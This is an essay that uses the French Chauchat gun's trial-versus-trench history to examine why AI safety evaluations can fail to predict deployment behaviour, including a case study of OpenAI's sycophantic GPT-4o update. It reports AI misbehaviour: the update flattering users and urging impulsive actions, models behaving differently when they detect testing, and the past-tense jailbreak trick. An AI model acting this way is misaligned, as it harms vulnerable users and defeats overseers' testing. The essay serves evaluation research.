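# The Chauchat machine rifle and the gap between testing and deployment in AI safety evaluation

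## What a trial shows, and what approval assumes

The Chauchat, the French army's light machine gun of the First World War, passed a firing trial in January 1913 and then jammed often in the muddy trenches. AI companies also test their systems before release. Can an AI system pass its safety tests and then fail after release, as the Chauchat did in the trenches?

Before an army adopts a weapon or issues it to troops, it holds a planned test called a trial. Testers fire a set number of rounds and count the stoppages, which are unintended halts in firing, such as when a cartridge fails to feed or an empty case sticks in the chamber. Engineers can learn from this whether a design works on a range. To learn whether it works for ordinary soldiers in ordinary dirt, an army needs an operational test, in which typical users handle the weapon under realistic conditions.

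Benchmarks and safety evaluations are rough counterparts in AI to a weapons trial. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which send a model a curated set of prompts and score the replies for toxicity, bias or some other harm. "Safety evaluation" is the wider term for any test meant to show whether, or how often, an AI system behaves harmfully. It includes red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and look for inputs that cause bad behaviour. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) separates evaluations of capabilities, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, from evaluations of propensities, such as whether it tends to flatter or deceive its users.

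Deploying an AI system means putting it to use with real users or on real tasks, as an army puts a gun into service. The conversations and tasks the system then handles are called production traffic. Researchers who work with this traffic may see only part of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) mostly uses ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who let OpenAI use their data. It excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex.

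A model also differs from a product. The model is the trained network, while the product people use adds instructions, tools, filters, memory and an interface. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show why the difference matters in *Not the Same Protector*. They wrote a story of about 120 words in which someone describes getting hurt in a fight over a personal belonging. They gave it to AI from four companies, thirty times each through the voice app, the text app and the API, the raw interface that software developers use. In the text apps, every reply told the person to get medical care. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini each gave that advice 25 times out of 30, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times. Through the API, every reply gave the advice, but none asked whether the person was safe.

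This was a single story, and the API ran different versions of the models from the apps, so the API figures combine the effects of interface and model version. The voice and text apps, though, carry the same model names in the paper's examples. A tester who only typed would have given all four a perfect score on medical advice. According to *Safe for Whom?*, most safety evaluations test the model on isolated prompts, without the product's interface or a particular user in mind.

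### Approval as an inference

A trial records how many times one gun stopped while firing a particular set of rounds on a particular range. The person who approves the gun has to infer from that record that guns of the same pattern will work when soldiers need them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes AI safety evaluation the same way, as an inference from test performance to behaviour in conditions that the test did not include, and argues that any such inference needs three things.

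To support approval, a trial needs enough tests, a condition Kaur calls statistical sufficiency. How many are enough depends on how rare the failure is. A model that produces something harmful once in every thousand prompts has a 59 percent chance of getting through a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited AdvBench, without a single harmful reply. A clean result is therefore more likely than not, even though the model is flawed. If the harm turned up once in every hundred prompts, the chance of a clean result would drop to about half a percent.

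It also needs test inputs that represent real use, a property called distributional validity. A gun that jams only when muddy will pass any number of trials on a clean range. When the mix of situations in the test differs from the mix in use, researchers call it distribution shift. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks match what real attackers type.

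Finally, good results have to generalise beyond the test items. A model may refuse when a user asks how to make something dangerous, then answer when asked how people made it in the past. Such a model has learned to refuse a particular wording. Kaur calls this behavioural safety, as opposed to structural safety, where the model avoids the harm however the request is worded.

Kaur presents these as minimum requirements, and they are incomplete. All three rest on the assumptions that the product released is the same as the one tested, and that people use it for the purpose the testers had in mind. An army can break the first assumption by changing how a gun is made, and the second by using the gun for a different job. AI adds a problem that guns don't have, since some models recognise that they are probably being tested and may behave differently as a result.

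Much of this falls under an older term, external validity, which is how far a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes it from internal validity, which is whether the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied, and construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The paper's example is a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. If an employer reads a forecast of a short stay as a sign of laziness, the problem is construct validity, even if the forecast is accurate. Using the system on a kind of worker absent from its data creates a problem of external validity.

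Judging a test's validity requires knowing what claim the test has to support, because the same flaw can be internal for one claim and external for another. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that stops an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps) after a fixed amount of text. If the designers want to measure the model's best performance, the cutoff makes the score invalid, and the problem is internal. If they only want to measure performance under that cutoff, the score is valid, but an external problem arises when someone applies it to a product with a different limit.

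*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides the question of whether a trial supports a claim about use into people, tasks and settings. We may learn little about experts at work from a study of novices doing short artificial exercises. Time also matters. Li and colleagues cite research on hate speech, whose targets and coded vocabulary keep changing, so a fixed set of test items that once measured it well can become outdated.

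Regulation also addresses external validity. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign must evaluate their riskiest models in a way that has both internal and external validity. One way to show external validity is to document how the test environment differs from the real-world context. Documenting a difference is much easier than removing it, but signatories must also test with tools and supporting software like those the model will have in use.

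### The evaluation gap

Over 100 experts helped to prepare the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which surveys the evidence up to December 2025. The report calls the shortfall an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, and gives three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks do not measure what their designers say they measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to test because the tester would have to prompt the model to do the dangerous thing.

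Benchmark scores, even decent ones, also do not settle how a system will behave with real people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. It seems safer to conclude only that the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests, since the researchers did measure the errors and so a test for them can exist. Bengio and colleagues also cite medical models with strong scores that still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They quote no rate, so this shows that high scores and unsafe answers can occur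 together, but not how often.

The remaining reason is that people use a general-purpose system in so many ways that nobody can foresee every way it will fail. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the past-tense trick, which simply rewords a request in the past tense. That such a simple change works is a reason to doubt that any test set is complete.

This list and Kaur's both include the mismatch between test and use. Bengio and colleagues' three reasons do not include the size of the test, which Kaur puts first and which is the only deficiency that more testing of the same kind can fix. Kaur also objects to the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For a harm that occurs in about one prompt in a hundred, existing benchmarks are mostly large enough for a clean result to count as real evidence, provided the other two conditions hold. They are far too small for much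 rarer harms.

How much this matters depends on who relies on the scores. Bengio and colleagues say that companies and governments base release decisions partly on evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* says that people who deploy an agent naturally take a good score to mean the agent is ready. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become "de facto deployment justifications" while missing the failures that matter most.

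The industry employees Li and colleagues interviewed said that they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions and relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One thought a good or bad benchmark score mattered little, except that it lets a company say "oh, my product is okay". Five interviews cannot establish what the industry does. If the pattern is general, though, published scores are a poor guide to why companies approve their products, and outsiders rarely get to examine the tests that do count. Those tests are probably closer to real use, but approval still depends on the same inference from test results to behavior in deployment.

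### What one gun can prove

A single case can show that something is possible. If a gun passed its trial and then failed at the front, passing a trial does not guarantee good service. With good enough records, the case can also show how the failure happened, including which defect the testers saw or missed, what changed afterwards, and who decided to go ahead anyway.

The Chauchat case cannot show how often weapons that pass their trials later fail. Estimating that would require a count of all the weapons that passed, including the many that went on to work and that nobody writes about. The Chauchat is famous because it failed. Adding ten more notorious guns would not help, because they would come from the same biased sample. Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons face the same difficulty, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the "n=1 problem" and possible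 biases in the historical record among the limits of arguing from precedent.

Kaur's mathematics closely parallels the case of a single harmful output from a model. If testers can reproduce the output, it is strong evidence that the model is capable of such output, which no number of clean results could rule out. But it is weak evidence of how often the model produces such output. Suppose one possible harm rate is twice the other. A single harmful output can at most double the odds in favour of the higher rate. In a long test, where the higher rate would have produced several harmful outputs, seeing only one can favour the lower rate.

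Historical cases are still useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the record of the oil and tobacco industries, but says it is not suggesting that AI companies share their motives or will follow the same path. *RiskLens* (2026), which deals with past AI incidents, uses an old failure to ask which circumstances made it possible, whether those circumstances are present now, and what would prevent a repeat. On this view, a case from a distant field can be more instructive than one that looks technically similar. The Chauchat comes from a very distant field. Its records can help explain what made its failure possible, but only evidence about AI can show whether the same circumstances exist in AI testing.

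## The Chauchat from its 1913 trials to the trenches

The Chauchat weighed about 20 pounds, and one man could carry and fire it. The French army classed it as a *fusil mitrailleur*, or machine rifle. The wartime version was the Model 1915 CSRG, whose initials come from its designers, Colonel Louis Chauchat and Charles Sutter; the factory manager, Paul Ribeyrolles; and the manufacturer, Gladiator. The main book on the gun is *Honour Bound* (1995) by Gérard Demaison and Yves Buffetaut. According to Forgotten Weapons, a website about historical firearms, they worked from declassified French military archives, including the army's surveys of its own troops. Members of the Great War Forum copied long passages of the book into a discussion that centurion (2007) started, including individual regiments' reports on how the gun performed in battle.

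### How the gun worked

The Chauchat was a long-recoil weapon, so its whole barrel slid backwards with every shot. The School of Automatic Arms, 40th Division's *Notes on Mechanism of the Chauchat Machine Rifle, Model 1915* (1918), a US Army training manual that draws on a French one, describes the cycle step by step. When a cartridge fires, the barrel and bolt travel back locked together and compress two springs. A catch holds the bolt at the rear while one spring pushes the barrel forward. As the barrel moves off, the head of the bolt turns and unlocks, the barrel slides clear of the empty case, and the ejector throws the case out. Then the bolt flies forward, pushes a new cartridge from the magazine into the chamber, locks and fires. In automatic fire, the returning barrel releases the bolt by itself, about 240 times a minute.

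All this depends on the barrel sliding freely. The manual lists reasons the barrel might stick at the rear, including dirt around it and swelling of its metal sleeve from heat. The gunner also had to hold the gun hard against his shoulder. If the whole gun jumped back, the barrel did not recoil far enough inside it to cock the mechanism, and the empty case stayed in the chamber.

The magazine held 20 rounds and was shaped like a half-moon, because the French 8 mm Lebel cartridge has a wide rim and a strong taper that make a stack of them curve. A spring pushed the cartridges up against two folded edges, called lips, which held the top one in the path of the bolt. The lips and sides were thin sheet metal. If the lips spread, two cartridges could rise at once. If the lips pinched, the top cartridge tipped downward, and if the sides bent, the cartridges stopped moving up. The manual describes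 four kinds of feeding stoppage and traces three to the magazine.

The magazine was also largely open on its right side, which let the gunner see how many rounds he had left but let in mud. This was a separate flaw from the thin metal, which bent, so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

### The trials of 1911 to 1913

Chauchat and Sutter began building prototypes at the Puteaux arsenal, near Paris, in 1903. Matthew Moss describes the official trials in an article on the pre-war guns. At the first, in November 1911, the gun broke its locking lugs, the projections that hold the bolt shut while a cartridge fires. At the second, in April 1912, testers fired another 1,500 rounds and damaged several more parts. They also had an out-of-battery detonation, in which a cartridge goes off before the bolt has locked behind it. This can wreck a gun and injure whoever is holding it.

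In June 1912 Chauchat moved to the state arms factory at Saint-Étienne, where he strengthened the bolt. Two prototypes of the new model were tested in January 1913. Each fired 2,500 rounds at what Moss calls a strenuous pace, with no major failures. They could sustain 100 rounds a minute in automatic fire and were acceptably accurate out to 600 metres. The only real complaint was that the thin magazines deformed and then failed to feed.

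The testers' report suggested that the weak magazines would not be a serious problem because the gun would mainly be used for static defence. At the time, the French army saw it as a light machine gun for fixed fortifications. The reasoning is plausible, since a crew in a fort can presumably keep its magazines on a shelf and throw away a bent one.

Firing 2,500 rounds takes at least 125 full magazines, so the trial gave each gun's magazines many chances to fail, and some of them did. The gun's general reliability is harder to judge from the trial, because only two guns were tested and Sutter was there to correct the angle of the feed ramp, help that an infantry section could not expect. Moss also gives no count of stoppages, so a trial with "no major failures" could still have had many minor ones.

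Overheating is also hard to reconcile with the 1913 results. When the army tested three production guns on a range in 1916, the guns first stopped after 300, 350 and 380 rounds of continuous automatic fire. Perhaps the 1913 testers paused long enough for the guns to cool or did not count overheating as a major failure, or perhaps the prototypes were better made.

No evidence has turned up that anyone tested the gun with mud, sand or dust at any of the three trials. Neither Moss nor the passages of *Honour Bound* on the forum mention such a test, though a short article can leave things out and the original reports might show otherwise. If the army expected to keep the gun in a fort, its testers had little reason to try it in dirt. The 1913 complaint about the magazine, as Moss reports it, was about bending, and nothing in his account suggests that the open side worried anyone.

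### From the range to a bicycle factory

After the January 1913 success the French government ordered 100 guns and a larger set of trials with troops. These would have been the gun's operational test, but they had still not begun when war broke out in August 1914, nineteen months later. (Another account dates the order for 100 guns to 1911 and their manufacture to 1913 and 1914. Moss himself later speaks of 188 guns, so the early numbers are not tidy.)

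Some of the pre-war guns did see combat, but in the air, where they were not exposed to trench mud. French airmen badly needed something better than rifles and pistols to shoot at German aircraft, so 65 of the guns went to two squadrons, which flew with them until late 1916.

The French infantry had no light machine gun. General Joseph Joffre, the commander-in-chief, asked for 50,000 machine rifles in April 1915 after a demonstration, and the production contract followed in October. The design already existed, fired the army's standard cartridge and could be made cheaply in a civilian factory. People also regarded it as thoroughly tested, although it had only been through three range trials, a demonstration and some use in aircraft. Moss records no attempt to hold the missing troop trials in the fourteen months between the start of the war and the contract.

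Gladiator made cars, motorcycles and bicycles in a suburb north of Paris. It used a simplified design to produce guns in great numbers, and their quality was very uneven. The barrel sleeve and the moving parts of the bolt were solid milled steel, and the barrels were cut down from Lebel rifle barrels. Much of the rest was mediocre stamped plate, held together by screws that worked loose with firing. Gladiator's guns also shot low and to the right because their sights were misaligned. The army soon noticed this but never corrected it.

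Tom Laemlein, in American Rifleman's *That 'Damned, Jammed Chauchat'* (2012), calls the manufacturing standards "criminally negligent". The collector Gus Byngelson, in RECOIL's *The Chauchat*, points out that firms outside the arms industry had less experience with weapons, but using them did not reduce the production of other guns. A second factory, SIDARME, joined production in October 1917 and generally made better Chauchats, but only 18,600.

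The gun had also changed in other ways, including the position of the magazine, which moved from the top in the Model 1911 to underneath in the Model 1915. Some of the problems at the front therefore have no bearing on the 1913 trial, since nobody in 1913 could have found a sighting error that Gladiator introduced three years later. The 1913 testers did, however, record the magazine fault that soldiers complained about in 1917.

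Demaison and Buffetaut report that the US Army also tested the production gun at Springfield Armory in June 1917, apparently with success. They asked the US National Archives for the test report in the 1990s, but archivists could not find it and had heard that most of the armory's records were lost or destroyed.

### What the regiments reported

French infantry began to receive the gun in numbers in 1916, and opinions of it were mixed. General Philippe Pétain ordered a regiment-by-regiment survey. Some accounts date it to late 1916, but centurion's forum discussion dates it to May 1917, and the regiments' replies support the later date. The 64th Infantry Regiment, for example, reported firing several thousand rounds between 19 and 30 April 1917. The confusion may come from an earlier survey. According to a forum member who knew the book, the army ran one in 1916 that included the range trials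 of three guns, and Pétain's survey the next year relied on questionnaires to the commanders of regiments, brigades and divisions.

The forum discussion reproduces thirteen replies, from twelve regiments (two of them replying together) and two divisions. Six of the replies blame the magazine. The 16th, 64th and 93rd Regiments describe weak or bent lips, and the 65th says the spring often failed. Three replies complain of mud or dirt. The 19th Regiment says that in rain and on muddy ground the guns fouled and some went out of action. The 65th wanted something to keep dirt out of the ventilation holes around the barrel, so a closed magazine alone would not have solved the dirt problem.

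Most of the replies were still favourable. The 105th Regiment was fully satisfied except with the magazines, and the 93rd called the gun an "excellent weapon in the hands of well-trained men". The 12th Infantry Division reported that fire from the Chauchats did much to defeat a German night attack on 5 and 6 May. The 116th Regiment complained of too many stoppages when its men fired on the move, and said they suffered from carrying the gun and its ammunition.

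The thirteen replies are a small, filtered sample. They were written by commanders rather than gunners, Demaison and Buffetaut chose which to print, and a forum member chose which of those to copy, though he said the rest were very similar. The replies are good evidence of what kinds of trouble the gun gave, but a poor guide to how much.

Accounts attribute either two thirds or 75 percent of all stoppages to the magazine. Neither figure appears in the quoted replies, and a questionnaire to colonels probably couldn't have produced either, since somebody would have had to log each stoppage. Another claim, which centurion had seen, is that dirt entering through the magazine jammed about 30 percent of the guns, but that is a share of guns, so it can't be compared with the other two figures. The magazine was very probably the largest single cause of stoppages. However, its share of stoppages doesn't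 show how often the gun stopped, and none of these accounts gives a figure for that, such as the average number of rounds between stoppages at the front.

General Headquarters passed the War Ministry a list of problems that included the quality of the magazines, protection against mud, the loads that gunners and carriers had to bear, and the ammunition. Firearms News' *The Chauchat* explains that the primer, the small cap that ignites a cartridge, tended to back out of the fired case and jam the mechanism. The army responded with a cartridge that had a crimp to hold the primer in.

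Demaison and Buffetaut add that the heavy machine guns also drew criticism in the same survey for trouble in mud and dust, and Byngelson says much the same of the German MG 08, whose cloth belts picked up dirt. According to Breach Bang Clear's *The Chauchat's Unique and Troublesome Magazine* (2020), however, the belt-fed guns mostly stayed in place, while a Chauchat gunner had to cross no man's land close to the ground with his magazines on him.

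### Heat, workarounds and repairs

When the Chauchat overheated, its barrel sleeve expanded and stuck at the rear until it cooled. Estimates of how many rounds this took vary widely. The School of Automatic Arms, 40th Division expected it after 300 or 400 rounds of automatic fire, or 700 to 1,000 single shots, which fits the French range trials of 1916. Laemlein gives 300 rounds for a clean gun but only 100 for a dirty one, followed by a wait of more than ten minutes. Another common figure is 120. A reader of Forgotten Weapons described a gun that froze after five magazines and came unstuck with a loud noise about ten minutes later. The 1916 figures are the most trustworthy because they were measured, but they come from three guns on a range. A worn gun in a dirty trench could well have seized sooner.

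It is less clear that overheating mattered much in battle. centurion had understood it to be the soldiers' main complaint, but none of the thirteen replies mentions it. Another forum member suggested that German counter-attacks in 1917 rarely justified firing 300 rounds without a break, because men broke cover in small groups for a few seconds at a time. The ammunition supply also suggests that overheating mattered little. According to the American manual, a gunner carried 160 rounds, and his two carriers had most of the team's 848.

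Soldiers found ways around the gun's faults. They loaded 18 or 19 rounds instead of 20, because a full magazine often failed to feed its first cartridge. They fired in short bursts or single shots, learned to correct for the sights, and kept their best magazines. Some oiled the inside of the magazine to help the cartridges slide, but Breach Bang Clear notes that this made stoppages from dirt more likely. The American manual has a drill for cleaning the gun during a battle. The gunner and first carrier strip and clean it behind cover while the second carrier stands guard with a rifle, and the platoon leader makes sure half of the guns are always firing.

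Clearing a stoppage could be dangerous. If the operating handle broke, a blow to the butt could send the bolt forward and fire a cartridge. A French soldier died this way on 20 September 1916, according to the manual.

The manual blames most stoppages on bad ammunition or on the gunner's carelessness or ignorance. It says that regiments with well-trained teams at Verdun and the Somme were enthusiastic about the gun, and that the complaints came from regiments with untrained men. An army school had an obvious interest in believing this, since training was the one thing it could improve. The 93rd Regiment's remark about well-trained men partly supports the claim. But the manual also calls the magazine one of the most delicate parts of the gun, and training could not fix its thin sheet metal.

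Late in 1917 the army issued stronger magazines, still with an open side, and canvas covers to keep mud off the gun while men carried it. Laemlein thinks these covers helped a little. The 65th Regiment had already complained that an earlier cover kept out neither rain nor dust. Fully enclosed magazines did well in tests in May and June 1918, too late to reach the troops before the war ended in November. More than five years had passed since testers complained about the magazine in 1913. The Belgian army was already testing a Chauchat with a closed magazine in the spring of 1917, though for a different cartridge.

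### Fort or attack?

Historians disagree about what the gun was for. In Moss's account of the 1913 report, the army meant it for static defence. Others say it was never meant for that, and that Colonel Chauchat designed it for attacking infantry to fire from the hip as they walked, an idea he had been pressing on the high command since the early 1900s.

Both versions may be true, since the inventor and the army may have wanted different things. The gun's light weight fits the colonel's idea better, because a fort has little use for a weapon that can be carried across a field. But the testers' tolerance of weak magazines depended on how the army planned to use the gun.

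In 1916, according to Firearms News, the effect of walking fire at Verdun and the Somme so impressed Joffre that he asked to double the original order. The following spring, the *Additif du 17 mars 1917 à l'Instruction provisoire du 1er février 1916* (1917) supplemented the regulations with two pages on firing the gun while walking.

Not all the regiments were convinced. In their replies to Pétain, the 116th wanted to use the gun in attacks only in exceptional cases, and the 19th found it awkward in attacks but said it did the work of a machine gun in defence. Defence here usually meant holding a newly captured German trench, rather than a fort, until heavier guns came up. The men had carried the Chauchat and its magazines there over shell-torn ground.

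### Was it a mistake to adopt the gun?

The Chauchat regularly appears on lists of the worst guns ever made. Its reputation comes partly from a badly made version for the American .30-06 cartridge, but the French gun also earned some of it. The Chauchat's defenders have a reasonable case, though some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

They first cite production numbers. French factories made about 262,000 Chauchats, more than any other automatic weapon of the war, and some 244,000 of them were in the French calibre. That total shows how badly the Allies needed such guns and how easy this one was to make. It is weak evidence of how well the gun worked, and the French army replaced it with a new design soon after the war.

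They also point to medals. On 31 August 1918 a French private named Carpentier fired his Chauchat as he advanced around the flank of a German position, and he and his comrades captured four machine guns and twenty-five gunners. He received the Croix de Guerre. Three Americans won the Medal of Honor with Chauchats, and American Rifleman's *The Chauchat Light Machine Gun* (2017) reprints their citations. These stories show that the gun could work in combat but not how often it did, because a gunner whose weapon jammed was unlikely to be cited for using it.

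The evidence from memoirs is a little more balanced. Demaison and Buffetaut claim that American veterans' memoirs and divisional histories contain no criticism of the French-calibre gun. Against this, centurion cites the history of the 353rd Infantry Regiment, whose men distrusted the Chauchat and left it behind as soon as it jammed. He takes these to be French-calibre guns because, he says, the American .30-calibre version never saw active service. He may be wrong, since the American records that Laemlein quotes list nine divisions with the .30-calibre gun in September 1918.

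The evidence of what the Germans thought of the Chauchat also conflicts. Laemlein has never seen a photograph of a German using one in the First World War and concludes that they apparently didn't try. But a forum member, Bob Lembke, recalled that his father's flamethrower company used captured Chauchats at Verdun in 1916 and paid a reward into its welfare fund for each one its men brought in. The company lived in barracks about 20 miles behind the front and went forward only to attack, so Lembke supposed that it could keep its guns clean. He concluded that a Chauchat was usually fairly reliable if clean, oiled and undamaged.

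Modern shooters have found much the same. The Chauchat that American Rifleman fired in 2017 had fewer stoppages than a Lewis gun fired the same day, once someone had tightened a loose collar and loaded the magazines properly. Forgotten Weapons' Chauchat ran flawlessly. In *Honour Bound*'s terms, these are further range trials, with clean guns and careful handlers, so it is not very surprising that their results resembled those of January 1913. American Rifleman's *This Old Gun* calls the Chauchat reasonably reliable "in good conditions", and few of the gun's critics would dispute that.

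The better argument for adopting the Chauchat is that France had no other machine gun an infantry section could carry in an attack. According to the Musée de l'Armée, the army's Saint-Étienne machine gun weighed 24 kilograms, its tripod weighed another 32.7, and it needed a crew of five. The British Lewis gun was nearly 10 pounds heavier than the Chauchat and much more expensive, and centurion says Britain had none to spare. Without the Chauchat, most French sections would have had more bolt-action rifles instead.

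The gun also changed what a section could do. By late 1917, French platoons were attacking in small groups built around a Chauchat and men with rifle grenades. The Chauchat pinned down a German machine-gun crew from the side while the grenadiers attacked it from the front. Riflemen alone could hardly have produced that volume of fire.

Still, a gun that jams often enough can be worse than no gun. In the American three-man team, the gunner and the first carrier had only revolvers besides the Chauchat, so a stoppage left the team with one rifle. Laemlein believes that many gunners died because of the magazine. He gives no number, and probably nobody could. Without a stoppage rate, we can't calculate whether the gun was better than none. The best evidence comes from commanders who saw it in use. In their thirteen replies, none of them asks the army to withdraw it. They ask for better magazines,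 protection from dirt and help carrying the ammunition. centurion had found hints that Pétain reached a similar view, that with so many guns in service and no replacement, the army would have to keep using them.

So adopting the Chauchat in 1915 looks defensible, even for someone who knew its faults, but leaving the magazine as it was is much harder to defend. The magazine was a cheap, detachable part, and the enclosed ones of 1918 suggest that a better one was possible without a new gun. Some defenders reply that the army regarded magazines as disposable, and that a soldier would drop a bent or dirty one and put in another. One reader of Forgotten Weapons, citing *Honour Bound*, says that at one point in 1917 factories were turning out 10,000 a week. But the American manual instructs the first carrier to refill empty magazines from loose rounds and the team to dry and oil them after use,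 which means soldiers were expected to keep their magazines.

When France signed the production contract in October 1915, the complaint about the magazines was more than two and a half years old. The signers may have known of the complaint and judged that there was no time for a redesign, or they may have known only that the gun had passed. Moss does not say whether any of them had read the 1913 report or noticed that it accepted the magazines only because the gun would stay in a fort.

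## Approval for one use, service in another

According to Moss, the testers tolerated weak magazines because they expected the gun to stay in a fort. By the time the army signed the production contract in October 1915, that was no longer the plan.

This can happen to any tested and approved product. Testers find a weakness, judge it harmless for the use they expect, and recommend approval. Then the owner finds a new use. By that time everyone remembers that the product passed, but nobody rereads the reasoning behind the approval. Engineers call a decision to accept a known fault a waiver. A waiver can be sensible when someone signs it but cause trouble later, if the reason for it stops being true and no one has the job of noticing. A line in the contract file limiting the thin magazines to fortress use might have been enough. The army was desperate in 1915 and would probably have bought the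 gun anyway, but it might also have ordered better magazines.

An approval covers a particular system, under particular conditions, for a particular use. If any of these changes, the approval lapses. The system may still be fine, but the old evidence is no longer enough to show it. Some of that evidence may still apply. A gun that shoots accurately from a fort should do the same from a trench, so the army had no need to repeat that part of the trial. But the judgement about the magazines depended entirely on where the gun would be used. A reviewer who learns of a new use therefore has the fairly small job of finding the judgements that depended on the old one.

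### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release a model that its own testers had doubts about.

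The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some replies more likely than others. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

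Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check. Offline evaluations scored the model on stored sets of problems in mathematics, coding and chat, and on its personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do and with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for dangerous capabilities and brought in red-teamers. Experienced staff did what they called "vibe checks", talking to the model to see whether it behaved as it should. A small number of users also received the new version in an A/B test, which compared two versions by their ratings, users' preferences between replies and how much people used them.

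The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. They were also more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off.

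No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a feeling, and it chose the numbers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product adds to every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

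This is easier to say in hindsight. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to work out why. Researchers spend their careers improving measured scores, and Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of measurements here, most of them favourable. A company that held back every update somebody found a little strange would release very little. We also don't know how often OpenAI's testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to say how much it should have counted.

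But OpenAI could have taken the doubt seriously by delaying the launch until it found out what the testers were reacting to. This might not have taken long. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the testers already had a name for the fault and lacked only a way to measure it. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review.

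OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. A sycophancy test would make that easier, though not automatic. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had one, but fairly asks what it would have shown. Somebody would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much, with favorable A/B results as a reason to launch. Even a precise test finding can be overridden, as it was when the Chauchat went into production with the magazines the French testers had complained about.

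### How far the 1913 report matches

In both cases experienced people noticed something wrong before release, and good results elsewhere outweighed it. The two decisions differ in most other respects.

The clearest difference is how much the testers knew. In 1913 they could name the part, how it failed and the consequence, so an engineer could have started on a stronger magazine right away. OpenAI's testers, at least by the company's account, could say only that something felt off, which nobody can fix without further work.

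The French testers argued from the gun's expected use, whereas OpenAI's reason for going ahead was that users seemed to like the model. OpenAI did not argue that sycophancy would be harmless given what people used ChatGPT for, so it did not waive a known defect on a condition that later failed. The episode is therefore a poor example of the full sequence.

It does, however, involve a change of use. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A flattering reply could do a lot of harm to somebody deciding whether to leave a marriage, though it does little harm to somebody who wants a spreadsheet formula. The Chauchat's use changed after its trial, but ChatGPT's had changed before the April checks, so the checks were already out of date. The safety tests focused mainly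 on malicious users, although the people at risk were often lonely or distressed.

Parts of OpenAI evidently knew about the new use well before the release process took account of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 staff were already worried about Replika, an app built on the company's technology whose users became attached to chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though that does not show that the chatbot caused them.

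Troop trials, which the French army never held, might have exposed the Chauchat's faults, since a gunner whose weapon jams is annoyed at once and will say so. OpenAI's A/B test was a trial with real users, and the model passed. Its fault was flattery, which pleases the person it may be harming. A trial in real use will miss a fault that users enjoy unless the testers have thought to measure it.

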